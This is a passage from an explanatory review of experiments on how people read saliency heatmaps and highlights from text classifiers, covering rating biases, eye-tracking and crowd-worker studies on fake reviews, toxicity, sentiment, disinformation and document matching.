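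Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than neutral words in the same shade. Readers seem to have partly judged how important the word would have been to them, which is easier than judging its importance to the model. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they saw no reason for it to matter. This habit could be a problem for reviewers who use shading to catch mistakes. A model that relies on punctuation has probably learned something wrong, and a reader who dismisses the red full stop would miss that.

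Schuff and colleagues ran two more studies. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in German sentences that a model was supposedly fact-checking, again with random shades. In the other, 60 new participants rated English reviews with real scores from a sentiment model. The scores came from integrated gradients, which combines gradient scores from several points between a blank input and the actual text. The table shows which factors had a significant effect on ratings of ordinary heatmaps.

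| Factor | English reviews, random shades | German fact-checking, random shades | English reviews, real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Sentences already seen | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the shade in the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no |
| Position, capitals, grammatical role | no | yes | no |
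| Word frequency | no | no | yes |

Apart from the shade, word length was the only factor that affected ratings in all three studies. The last study collected 3,000 ratings of ordinary heatmaps, compared with 7,500 in the first, so it may have missed some smaller effects.

Most of these effects are curves, so no single number describes their size, but the German results allow a rough estimate for capital letters. A word in full capitals scored 1.91 higher than a lower-case word on the statistical model's scale. Neighbouring ratings are 1.3 to 2.1 apart on that scale, so full capitals raised a word's rating by about one point out of seven, though the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about double that. An initial capital raised the rating by about a quarter of a point.

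### Bars and corrected colours

The study with real scores also tested two ways of reducing these biases. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with a bar for each word instead of colour. All the bars had the same width and fixed top and bottom, so a long word no longer got a larger patch of colour.

The bars removed the effect of word length and lowered ratings overall by a third to a half of a point. A word's rank still affected its rating, although Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars' fixed top and bottom to stop people from comparing words within a sentence. Bars also take up room, a drawback in a document of several thousand words.

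The colour correction used the statistical model from the first study to predict how readers would misjudge each word. It computed a bias score:

*b* = *p* − *p*_ref

Here *p* is the predicted importance of the word in its actual sentence, and *p*_ref is the predicted importance of the same original shade in a neutral reference context. If *p* is 5.0 and *p*_ref is 4.4, the bias is 0.6, so the software makes the word slightly lighter. It cycles through the words many times, adjusting each in turn, because changing one shade can change the ranks of the others.

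With the corrected colours, ratings no longer rose during the session, which Schuff and colleagues count as a success. The evidence is thin, since the rise was not significant for the ordinary heatmaps in that study either (p = 0.26). Word length still affected ratings, but the effect had a different shape. Sentence length now had a strong effect, which it did not have with the ordinary heatmaps. The correction also raised ratings overall, by between half a point and a full point.

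The correction also has a practical problem. It depends on how many sentences the reader has already seen, so the same score could appear in different shades early and late in the day, and a reviewer comparing two documents would have no way to know this. Bars have better support, but only as a remedy for the effect of word length.

### The effect of neighbouring words

A heatmap gives each word its own shade, but people read in phrases. In "The company has been headquartered in New York since its IPO", a reader may find it hard to judge the importance of "York" without looking at "New". *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the shade of one word changes how important people think the next word is.

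They used the same rating task with 150 English sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model. In one experiment, 64 crowdworkers saw random shading. In the other, 36 saw shading based on SHAP scores from BART, a 2019 language model. The software scaled the SHAP scores by the same factor in every sentence, so a given shade always stood for the same score, unlike with min-max scaling. In the analysis, two adjacent words counted as a phrase if they belonged together grammatically and occurred together unusually often, as "ice hockey" does.

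When words were shaded at random, people's rating of a word's importance shifted towards the shade of the word to its left if both belonged to the same phrase. For example, a dark "New" made a moderately shaded "York" seem more important. Psychologists call this assimilation. Neighbouring words outside the phrase had the opposite effect, called contrast, so a dark "since" made "York" seem less important. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people take in a familiar phrase as a whole but compare unrelated words with each other.

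The experiment with SHAP scores also found that neighbouring words affected ratings, but in a different pattern. Only the right-hand neighbour in a phrase had a significant effect. It pulled the rating of lightly shaded words towards its own shade and pushed the rating of moderately shaded ones away. Jacovi and colleagues think the pattern may differ because neighbouring SHAP scores are related to each other, while random shades are not. The effects were small compared with that of the word's own shade, and some only just reached significance. A designer can't use these results to predict how people will misread a particular phrase.

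Jacovi and colleagues call their study a proof of existence because it covers only English text, colour shading and crowdworkers. It confirmed that word length and the number of sentences already seen affect ratings, whether the shades are random or based on SHAP scores. Sentence length had no effect in either experiment. They question whether developers should keep presenting scores word by word. Shading "New York" as one unit would at least remove the conflict between its two halves.

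### Where readers look

Ratings show what people conclude when asked about a single word, but not which words they look at unprompted. Eye-tracking measures this by using a camera to record when a reader's eyes stop briefly on a word (a fixation) and when they jump to another (a saccade).

The results suggest that highlights attract the eye but don't fully control it. *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (Huth, Koch and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Chi and colleagues (2007) in which about half of all fixations fell on highlighted areas. Some of those highlights came from software that picked out relevant keywords. The paper also describes an experiment by Yeari and colleagues (2017) in which people also looked at important words that weren't highlighted, and the highlights had no significant effect on what readers remembered.

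Huth and colleagues tested 12 readers on short texts about animals. They highlighted about half the facts in some texts, put icons beside them in others, and left the rest plain. After each text, the reader answered a question about one fact, which might or might not have been marked. Reading took 50 to 55 seconds on average in all three versions. Accuracy was lowest with highlights, at 40%, and highest with icons, at about 50%, but the difference was not significant. With 12 people and five texts per version, the experiment could have detected only large differences.

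The readers spent a smaller share of their time on facts with icons than on highlighted facts or the same facts in plain text. They felt significantly more rushed with highlights than with icons or plain text. Almost all of them still preferred marked text to plain text, and many said it helped them find or remember the relevant parts, though their answers did not support this.

*Do Highlighted Keywords and Hyperlinks Improve Reading?* (2026) compared two groups of undergraduates, 42 students in total. One group read a plain specialist text, and the other read it with marked key terms and links. The groups' eye movements did not differ significantly. *Human Cognition for Mitigating the Paradox of AI Explainability* (Lee, Kwon and Cha, 2024), however, tested highlights built from records of where people look when they read. These highlights reduced decision time for proficient readers, with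 no significant change in accuracy.

None of these experiments showed people the words behind an AI's decision, so they are evidence about marked text in general. A reviewer who knows that a model made the marks may treat them with more suspicion or more respect.

Agreement with human markings, the usual measure of plausibility, is also an imperfect guide to which words a reader will stop at. *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles from Eye Tracking* (2022) compared the words that readers' eyes dwelt on, the words that annotators marked and the words that models weighted most in tasks about a text's style. The three sets differed substantially. Some words that held readers' eyes also had high model scores, although annotators had not marked them.

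### Reading, learning and deciding with highlights

In *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) observed people doing a task much closer to a reviewer's job and then interviewed them about it. Thirty participants, who all had or were studying for a graduate degree in a scientific or technical field, judged whether medical abstracts belonged to a topic a simple classifier had predicted, such as mortality or surgery. Each judged 12 abstracts in a plain interface and 12 in an interface that showed the classifier's confidence and could highlight sentences. The participants did not know that half the predictions in each set were wrong.

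The classifier scored each sentence by itself, giving a probability *p* that the sentence belonged to the topic. The software turned this into a shade:

shade = max(0, *p* − 0.5) / 0.5

A sentence with a probability of 0.95 gets a shade of 0.9, and one with 0.60 gets 0.2. Any sentence below 0.5 gets no shading, whether its probability is 0.49 or 0.02. The software then sorts the shades into five levels.

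| | Plain interface | With confidence and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.0% | 63.1% |
| Right topics accepted | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Wrong topics accepted (calculated from the other results) | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Time per abstract | 105 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Confidence in own performance, out of 7 | 3.70 | 5.17 |

The gain in accuracy was well within what chance could produce, while the increases in time and confidence were significant. Participants always got the highlights and the confidence value together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The interviews give some idea of what each contributed.

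Twenty-one of the 30 participants used the confidence value to form an expectation before they read anything, and a high value led them to expect an easy decision. Sixteen said the highlights changed how they read. Some started with the highlighted sentences or spent more time on them, and others read only those sentences. Eleven said the highlights helped them finish faster, though participants were slower on average with the new interface. Participants spent some of the extra time working out whether to trust the features and some rereading abstracts with low confidence or few highlights.

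Sixteen participants also used the highlights to learn about an unfamiliar topic. One repeatedly saw "plasma" in highlighted sentences and concluded that the word was a good sign of haematology. Others looked up terms because they appeared in highlighted sentences. This is useful if the classifier has picked up real features of the topic, but readers may also learn its mistakes and then be less able to spot them.

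Twenty-three participants used the highlights to double-check a decision they had already made, and twenty-five used them to question the classifier's prediction. When the most heavily shaded sentences made no sense for the topic, one participant took this as confirmation of an error. In another case, a participant could see why the prediction was wrong because the highlighted sentence contained words related to the topic but was about future research.

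Some participants accepted a wrong topic after seeing a high confidence value and familiar keywords in the highlights, without checking whether the keywords concerned the article's main subject. The classifier had made the same error because it counted words without using their context. Participants also made this mistake in the plain interface, so the highlights did not create it, but they emphasized the misleading words to people who were already unsure.

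Other mistakes came from misunderstanding the display. Twelve participants thought a darker sentence contained more keywords, when a single strong keyword could darken a sentence by itself. Two ignored the highlights whenever the confidence value was low, although the shaded sentences might still have been the most relevant. Some skipped unshaded sentences that contained important information.

The training video may have encouraged that last habit by telling participants that unhighlighted sentences "contain no evidence". But the formula leaves a sentence unhighlighted only because the classifier, given that sentence alone, would not assign it to the topic. A sentence with a probability of 0.45 may well contain some evidence for the topic, and one with 0.02 may be the best evidence against it.

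### What a reader can infer from a dark or blank word

Readers draw different conclusions from the same shading. Schuff and colleagues point out that people mark text for many reasons, such as to summarise it, pick out examples or flag what is surprising. A reader who takes a heatmap for a summary will assume that the blank text doesn't matter, but one who takes it for a few examples of the evidence will assume much less about that text.

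Strictly, a heatmap shows only that one word scored higher than another by a certain method. Anything more needs further support.

| What the reader may conclude | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Dark: the model used this word | Evidence that the scores are faithful for this model |
| Dark: this is true evidence | Reading the passage and knowing the subject |
| Dark: this supports the label | A display that separates words for and against the label |
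| Blank: this is irrelevant to the decision | Reading the passage |
| Blank: the model checked this and found nothing against its label | Nothing in an ordinary heatmap |
| Blank: the model did not process this | A separate mark for text that the software left out |

Reviewers can easily read too much into a dark word because the conclusions in the table usually go together. When a model is right for good reasons, the dark word influenced it, supports the label and is true evidence. When the model is wrong, some of these conclusions hold and others don't, so the reviewer needs to distinguish them. In the study by Qu and colleagues, the sentence about future research influenced the classifier and counted towards its label, but it was poor evidence about the article's subject.

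A dark word may or may not support the label, depending on how the heatmap is designed. In that study, a shaded sentence counted towards the topic by the classifier's estimate. An attention heatmap can't show whether a word counts for or against the label, because attention weights are never negative. SHAP and LIME give negative scores to words that count against the label, but readers can see this only if the display uses a second colour for those scores. If the software leaves those words unshaded, the strongest evidence against the label looks the same as irrelevant words.

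Blank text is more dangerous because reviewers may skip it. One participant in the sentiment study by Schuff and colleagues gave a word the lowest rating and commented that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". But a low score doesn't mean that the model failed to process the word. A low score also looks the same on the screen as a missing one, and in the tool built by Norkute and colleagues, scores were missing at the end of long court cases.

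Reviewers may most want to believe that the model checked a blank passage and found nothing wrong. No score in this section measures whether it did. An unusual liability clause on page 40 of a contract will be blank if the model gave it little weight, and just as blank if the model misread it.

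## Experiments on judging short texts

In the study by Qu and colleagues, accuracy was about three points higher when highlights were shown with a confidence value, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Since 2019, larger experiments have tested the same idea on crowd workers, who are paid to do small online jobs, by having them judge short texts with known answers, such as hotel reviews or website comments. In the experiments with the strongest controls, adding highlights to the model's label did not make people more accurate.

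### Fake hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowd workers had written the fakes. The model was a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It labelled 87% of the 320 test reviews correctly.

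The software highlighted the ten words with the largest weights in each review, either all in one colour or as a heatmap with darker blue for larger weights. These highlights are faithful to the model because its output is the sum of the word weights. The colour did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", since that would have revealed the label.

Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each after three practice examples.

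| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The label and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (Model alone) | 87.0% |

Two further groups saw highlights without the label, one as a heatmap and the other in a single colour. They did slightly but significantly better than people who saw only the review, but the heatmap group did not do significantly better than the single-colour group. Lai and Tan suspect that even the small gain over the review alone came from the practice examples. One was a fake review with many highlighted instances of "my", and a participant reported looking for the same pattern afterwards.

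Most of the improvement therefore depended on showing the label. The label alone added 10.8 points, and the heatmap added another 10.6 on top of it. That second gain looks like strong evidence for heatmaps, but participants who were close to guessing could improve just by accepting more labels from a model that was right 87% of the time. With the heatmap, they followed the label in 78.7% of cases. Someone who accepted that share of the labels at random would have an accuracy of

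0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

or 71.2%. The participants scored 72.5%, so telling right labels from wrong ones added little more than a point. The same figures imply that they accepted about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones.

Lai and Tan also showed one group the label with randomly chosen words highlighted. This group followed the model in 73.4% of cases, significantly more often than people who saw the label alone, though less often than people who saw the real heatmap. So some of the heatmap's persuasive effect came from the mere presence of coloured words. People also followed the model more often when told it was about 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, than when told nothing about its accuracy. This effect largely disappeared when the statement added that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times".

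### Online toxicity

An experiment on catching errors needs a model that makes many of them and that people can't do well simply by agreeing with. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) designed the experiment in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* to meet both requirements. They hired 480 crowd workers, who each read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and predicted what share of people would find each comment toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. A separate group of 108 workers had supplied the correct answers by rating the comments, and each comment received 54 ratings.

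The model was a pair of recurrent networks. The first selected words from the comment, and the second made a prediction from those words alone. The software highlighted the selected words in a single shade of red. The model chose the correct band out of four for 86% of ordinary comments. Carton and colleagues deliberately picked many comments that it got wrong, so its accuracy on the final sample was 37.5%. They warned participants that the model was "not entirely reliable".

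Each of the six conditions had 80 participants. In the table, a false negative is a toxic comment judged non-toxic, and a false positive is the reverse.

| Condition | Accuracy | Agreement with model | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
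| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and all selected words | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and one selected passage | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.7 |
| Prediction and toxic keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |
| (Model alone) | 37.5% | 100% | 39.6% | 22.9% | – |

Once people could see the model's prediction, highlights made no difference to their accuracy. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, so it could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one. Highlights also didn't change how often people agreed with the model. Seeing the prediction had more influence. People who saw it agreed with it 53.5% of the time, while the answers of people who didn't see it matched it 43.2% of the time. Those who saw it were more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when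 it was wrong.

Highlights changed the kinds of mistakes people made. When people saw no prediction, highlights raised false negatives from 27.6% to 35.3% and lowered false positives from 17.9% to 13.3%, both significant changes. When people saw the prediction, the changes went in the same directions but were smaller and not significant.

The likely cause is that the model tends to highlight few or no words in a comment it classifies as harmless, so an insult it misses appears in plain black text. When the model predicted toxicity, participants could inspect the red words and sometimes disagree with the prediction. When it predicted no toxicity, they had little or nothing to inspect, and the highlighting feature made them more inclined to agree. A moderator who responded this way would remove fewer harmless comments but leave more abuse online.

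Highlights also saved time compared with showing the prediction alone. Seeing a prediction slowed people down by 1.7 seconds per comment, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own view, and adding highlights removed the delay. For someone who reads 1,000 comments a day, that would save about half an hour. But on this sample, where the model was unusually inaccurate, showing the prediction and highlights did not make people noticeably faster or more accurate than showing only the comment.

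The keyword highlights came from a separate, much simpler classifier that treats certain words as toxic in any context. They didn't necessarily match the model's reasons, but people did about as well with them as with the selected words. So the faithfulness of the highlights made no measurable difference here. Carton and colleagues suggest that the words were easy to find, and that the hard part of the task was predicting how other people would react to them.

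### Beer reviews, book reviews and law-school tests

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues looked at earlier experiments in which explanations had improved people's accuracy. In all of them, the AI alone did better than the people it was helping. These experiments included the study by Lai and Tan and a follow-up, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which first taught people the patterns behind the model's labels. In one comparison from the follow-up, people scored 54.6% alone and 74.0% with help, while the model scored 86.3%, so replacing those people with the model would have raised accuracy more than any explanation did.

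Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 remained in each condition after screening. In two of the tasks, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews, of beers in one task and books in the other, was mostly positive or mostly negative. The model, a fine-tuned version of the 2019 language model RoBERTa, classified 84% of the reviews correctly. They used LIME to choose which words to highlight.

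The third task was 20 multiple-choice logical reasoning questions in the style of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI, another version of RoBERTa, got 65% right, and people in a pilot study got 67%. Highlights can't show that one statement contradicts another, so one of the researchers prepared explanations of a sentence or two. The LSAT results therefore apply to written explanations rather than to highlights.

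The baseline was strong because it showed participants the AI's confidence as well as its answer. For the reviews, the researchers had adjusted this confidence so that it better matched how often the model was right. Other groups also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, or explanations of both that answer and the next most likely one. In the reviews, the explanations of both answers were highlights in two colours.

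On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's label and confidence, and 88% when highlights were added. The difference between the last two scores is well within chance. Showing the AI's answer and confidence raised accuracy by 2.2% on the book reviews and 20.1% on the LSAT questions, relative to people working alone. No kind of explanation significantly improved on that in either task. In all three tasks, every group with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, a result known as complementary performance.

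The way the AI's errors were spread across the reviews suggests why confidence worked so well. Of the 25 beer reviews on which the AI was most confident, it got only one wrong. It got seven wrong among the other 25. Imagine a participant who accepts every label in the confident half and judges the rest unaided, with the usual human accuracy of 82%:

24 + 0.82 × 25 = 44.5 out of 50, or 89%

The close match with the actual result is partly luck, since people may well find the low-confidence reviews harder than the others. But it shows how much a reader can gain from the confidence value alone. Highlights could add to this only by helping readers catch the one confident error or judge the difficult reviews.

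On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out in the overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer regardless of whether it was correct.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people were 5% more accurate with highlights than with confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because the AI's mistakes on book reviews were mostly obvious to people. Participants learned the correct answer after each review, so they could see the AI fail and begin to distrust it. In a sample of written responses, 30% of participants in the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% in the beer task and 11% in the LSAT task. Since each set of reviews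 contained only eight wrong labels, one or two unusual reviews could also have caused this result.

Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce the harm from explaining wrong answers. Their "adaptive explanation" highlighted words for the opposite label whenever the AI's confidence was below a threshold. People then agreed with these low-confidence answers less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting a label helps only if the reader can then work out the right answer. In another version, a researcher chose the highlighted phrases by hand instead of using LIME. This made no significant difference either, so poor highlighting is unlikely to be the main reason for the disappointing results.

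### Disinformation

*The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared 406 crowd workers with 27 journalists. Participants rated the truthfulness of eight news items about the environment, crime and gender, first on their own and again after seeing the AI's rating. The researchers wrote the AI's ratings themselves instead of using a model, and deliberately made two wrong, presenting one fake item as true and one true item as fake.

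Each participant used one of three versions of the tool. The first showed only the AI's rating. The second added a readability grade and highlights, with yellow for claims that bore on the item's truth and light blue for emotional language. The third showed the rating and a short written explanation. Humans made both the highlights and the explanations, which Schmitt and colleagues describe as an idealised version of what a future system might produce.

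| | Crowd workers | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's rating | 73% | 88% |
| After seeing it, all versions together | 82% | 89% |
| (AI alone) | 75% | 75% |

The crowd workers improved significantly, but the journalists did not. These results combine all three versions, so much of the crowd workers' gain may have come from the rating rather than the explanations.

Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowd workers in the version with highlights, but not in the version with written explanations. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations brought crowd workers almost up to the journalists' level. But each version had at most ten journalists, so a real difference could easily have failed to reach significance.

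Written explanations have a plausible advantage over highlights because they can add facts from outside the article, while highlights can only point to words already in it. For example, if an article attributes an invented quotation to a minister, shading the quotation doesn't show the reader that it was invented, but a written explanation can state that the minister never said it.

On the two items that the AI rated wrongly, both crowd workers and journalists became less accurate after seeing its output, and crowd workers followed the wrong ratings more than journalists did. Schmitt and colleagues report that the version with written explanations led to overreliance, although crowd workers also seemed to do best overall with that version.

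Since no model produced these highlights, the experiment can't show how well attention weights or saliency scores would have worked. Schmitt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Mohseni and colleagues (2021) that did use attention to highlight news stories. The highlighting helped people form a more accurate idea of what the AI could and couldn't do, but didn't improve their performance on the task.

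### Why the marked words look right when the label is wrong

A classifier often mislabels a text because the text contains words that usually go with the wrong label, and a faithful highlight will mark those words. In one book review used by Bansal and colleagues, the writer was mostly negative, but the AI labelled the review positive with 62.7% confidence. The tool highlighted the most positive sentence in the review, and a reader who stopped there would have missed the negative ending.

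If the label had been right, the highlight would also have fallen on a positive sentence, so the reader can't learn much from seeing that the marked words fit the label. Suppose, for example, that an AI labels 84 of 100 reviews correctly, and that the highlights look convincing for 90% of the right labels and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Right labels | Wrong labels | Chance that the label is right |
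|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 84 | 16 | 84% |
| Convincing highlights | 75.6 | 12.8 | 86% |
| Unconvincing highlights | 8.4 | 3.2 | 72% |

A convincing highlight should raise the reader's confidence in the label by only about two points. Even when the highlight is unconvincing, the label is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the reader would still have to judge the review for themselves. In several experiments, people reacted to highlights much more strongly than this, and in the hotel study they did so even when the highlighted words were random.

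Highlights can expose an error when they fall on words that make no sense for the label. One participant in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times" and became more cautious about its advice. Participants in the study by Qu and colleagues caught some errors in the same way. But this works only if the model fails for an odd reason and the reader can recognise it as odd. Most readers don't know which words distinguish a fake hotel review from a genuine one, so if the model highlights "Chicago", they can't tell whether it has found a real pattern or made a mistake.

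When a model makes a mistake because it missed something, the heatmap may not mark any words for the reviewer to judge. The missed insults in the toxicity experiment are the clearest example. Errors can also come from a sarcastic tone or a final sentence that reverses everything before it. In those cases, there may be no single word with enough weight to be shaded.

Highlights also help little on short texts because the reader can already see everything. Participants spent about 17 seconds on each beer or book review and about 10 seconds on each Wikipedia comment. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when checking them took much less effort than doing the task. To check a highlighted phrase in a beer review, the reader has to read the rest of the review, which amounts to doing the whole task.

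Highlighting the words for and against the AI's label in two colours partly counters people's tendency to accept wrong labels. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, explaining only the AI's label increased acceptance of wrong labels more than explaining both sides did. But two-colour highlights did not improve decisions overall, because readers still had to decide which side of a mixed review was stronger.

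### What crowd workers can show about trained reviewers

Crowd workers earn a few dollars for judging texts that don't matter to them. They may skim the text and follow the AI, whereas a trained reviewer knows the subject and has to answer for mistakes. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that their task was very different from real moderation, in which trained people apply a community's rules to comments, usually after someone has reported them. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts in fields such as medical diagnosis.

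This is a serious objection to the hotel-review experiment, where people without help were barely better than chance, but a weaker one to the experiments on sentiment. Judging whether a beer review is positive needs no training, and participants working alone got 82% right. Bansal and colleagues also gave them a reason to try by paying a bonus for every correct answer and another for accuracy above 90%. Participants couldn't earn the second bonus by blindly following the AI, which was right 84% of the time. Careless participants don't seem to explain the toxicity results either, since the results hardly changed when Carton and colleagues removed the 22 people with unusually low accuracy.

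The journalists in the study by Schmitt and colleagues gained almost nothing from the AI's help, but they were also less likely than crowd workers to follow its wrong ratings. Expertise may therefore protect against some of the harm. If so, crowd-worker experiments would be a poor guide to how often professionals over-rely on AI. With 27 journalists and only two wrong ratings, the study was too small to estimate the size of any such protection.

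*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared data from different kinds of people, including the participants in the hotel, beer and book experiments and a group of expert dermatologists. Explanations did not make the dermatologists more accurate than the AI's diagnosis alone did. The dermatologists judged images of skin, so this is only indirect evidence about text, but it shows that the lack of benefit isn't confined to crowd workers.

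Berger and colleagues also found that people often erred by ignoring good advice. Across ten datasets without explanations, people who disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time. These results complicate the usual worry that people rely on AI too much. A display that only makes people more willing to accept advice may lead them to accept more correct advice, but also more wrong advice.

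One proposal for avoiding the problem is to have a person and the AI judge each case separately, and to have a second person decide when they disagree. Its accuracy was estimated from the existing data, not a new experiment. By these estimates, it was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results were on the hotel reviews, where the second person was almost guessing. The procedure also takes more human work, because a second person must judge every case on which the first person and the AI disagree, which was 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

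This reanalysis is recent, but its data on explained advice about texts come only from the hotel, beer and book experiments, which used a linear classifier and RoBERTa, so it doesn't show how people respond to highlights from current language models. Those models would probably mislabel fewer beer reviews, which would make accepting their labels a better strategy but also give reviewers less practice in spotting errors. In the newer *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, plain-sentence explanations also failed to help people tell right advice from wrong.

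Highlights can fail to expose errors to experts as well as other readers, because a marked phrase that supports a wrong label can look convincing to anyone. An expert can do better by using knowledge that isn't in the text, as a journalist might by recognising a false claim. Professional reviewers also often have far more to read, and a highlight that would be useless on a beer review may help someone find one clause in a long contract.

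## Experiments on checking longer documents

Researchers have tested whether highlights help people check longer texts, including news articles of a few hundred words, research abstracts, and contracts of about 1,650 words. Highlights saved time in several of these experiments, but they improved decisions only when the software had searched for text relevant to the reader's question. Highlights that explained a model's score made people faster but less accurate.

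### Matching a summary to an article

Some jobs involve matching documents, such as finding reviewers whose past papers fit a journal submission or comparing CVs with a job description. Software narrows down the candidates by giving each an affinity score, which measures how similar two documents are, and a person makes the final choice. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether highlights in the candidate documents would help.

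Specialists such as editors are hard to recruit for experiments, so 271 crowd workers did a simpler version of the task. They read a short summary and three news articles, and had three minutes to pick the article that the summary came from. Each article came with an affinity score. To compute it, a language model called DistilBART turned the summary and the article into vectors, **u** and **v**, and the software measured the angle between them:

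score = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Each participant answered 16 questions. Four were easy because the three articles were about different events. In the 12 hard questions, the articles shared a topic and differed only in small details. Where more than one article fitted the summary, Kim and colleagues added a detail found only in the right article. For example, one summary described the eruption of the Calbuco volcano in Chile. All three articles covered the main facts, but only one mentioned that volcanic flows had raised river levels.

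Picking the article with the highest score gave the right answer to every easy question but to only a third of the hard ones, which is no better than picking at random from the three articles.

One group, a prediction-only baseline, saw only the summary, the articles and the scores. Four other groups also saw highlights. In the SHAP group, words that raised the affinity score were blue-green and words that lowered it were pink, with darker colours for larger effects. In another group, a summarising model called BERTSum picked three key sentences from each article, and the software marked them in a single colour.

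Kim and colleagues designed the last two kinds of highlights for this task. The software compared each summary sentence with every sentence in an article and highlighted the three most similar ones. Each summary sentence had its own colour, which was darker for closer matches and darkest for phrases that matched word for word. A participant checking the sentence about river levels could look for its colour in each article and see whether the article mentioned them.

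The two versions measured similarity differently. The first, called Co-occurrence, used ROUGE-L, which looks for words that two sentences share in the same order. If the longest shared sequence has *L* words and the sentences have *m* and *n* words, then:

similarity = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

For example, "volcanic flows made river levels rise" and "river levels rose due to volcanic flows" share four words, but only two of them in the same order, so the similarity is 4/13, or 0.31. The second version, Semantic, used the Sentence-BERT model to turn each sentence into a vector, then compared the vectors using the same formula as the affinity score. This makes it better at recognising paraphrases.

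| Highlights | Accuracy on hard questions | Seconds per hard question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 41.7 |
| SHAP | 35.2% | fewer than with none |
| BERTSum sentences | 36.7% | 48.9 |
| Co-occurrence | significantly higher than with none | fewer than with none |
| Semantic | 58.6% | 32.9 |
| (Highest score alone) | 33.3% | – |

Out of 12 hard questions, the average participant got 5.6 right without highlights, 4.2 with SHAP and 7.0 with the Semantic highlights. Two of the four kinds of highlights significantly reduced accuracy, and the other two significantly improved it. On the easy questions, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group did slightly worse than the score alone.

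### Why the task-specific highlights did better

SHAP explains the affinity score, which was useless for choosing between the articles on the hard questions. Much the same words probably gave each volcano article its high score. Even perfectly faithful highlights would therefore have drawn attention to what the articles had in common, when participants needed to find the difference. In the volcano example, the SHAP highlights did not visibly mark the passage about river levels.

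The BERTSum highlights also missed that passage, but for a different reason. BERTSum picks the sentences that best summarize the article, regardless of the reader's question, and these often leave out the minor details that distinguish one report of an eruption from another. Participants in this group may have read the highlighted sentences first and then had to search the rest of the article anyway, which would explain why they were slower as well as less accurate.

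The SHAP group was faster than the group without highlights. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer, and a larger one if it was quick, so they had a reason to take shortcuts. The SHAP group's accuracy of 35.2% is close to what they would have got either by always following the highest score or by guessing, so the result doesn't show whether SHAP made people rely more on the model or just read less carefully.

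The task-specific highlights do not explain the model, as Chen and Talwalkar (2023) emphasise in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*. The software searches the documents for similar sentences and phrases, regardless of what the affinity model has done with them. They also describe an experiment with professional fraud analysts in which LIME, SHAP and a third explanation method did not improve on showing the model's score alone. The analysts were judging online purchases, so the highlights marked details of a transaction instead of words in a document.

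The experiment favoured the task-specific methods in one respect. Kim and colleagues put the deciding detail from the right article into the summary, so software that searches for matching sentences had a good chance of finding it. Such a search would not help a recruiter decide whether five years in a laboratory make up for a missing degree, because there is no matching sentence to find. The articles were also short enough to show every highlight at once, which Kim and colleagues think may be impractical for longer documents.

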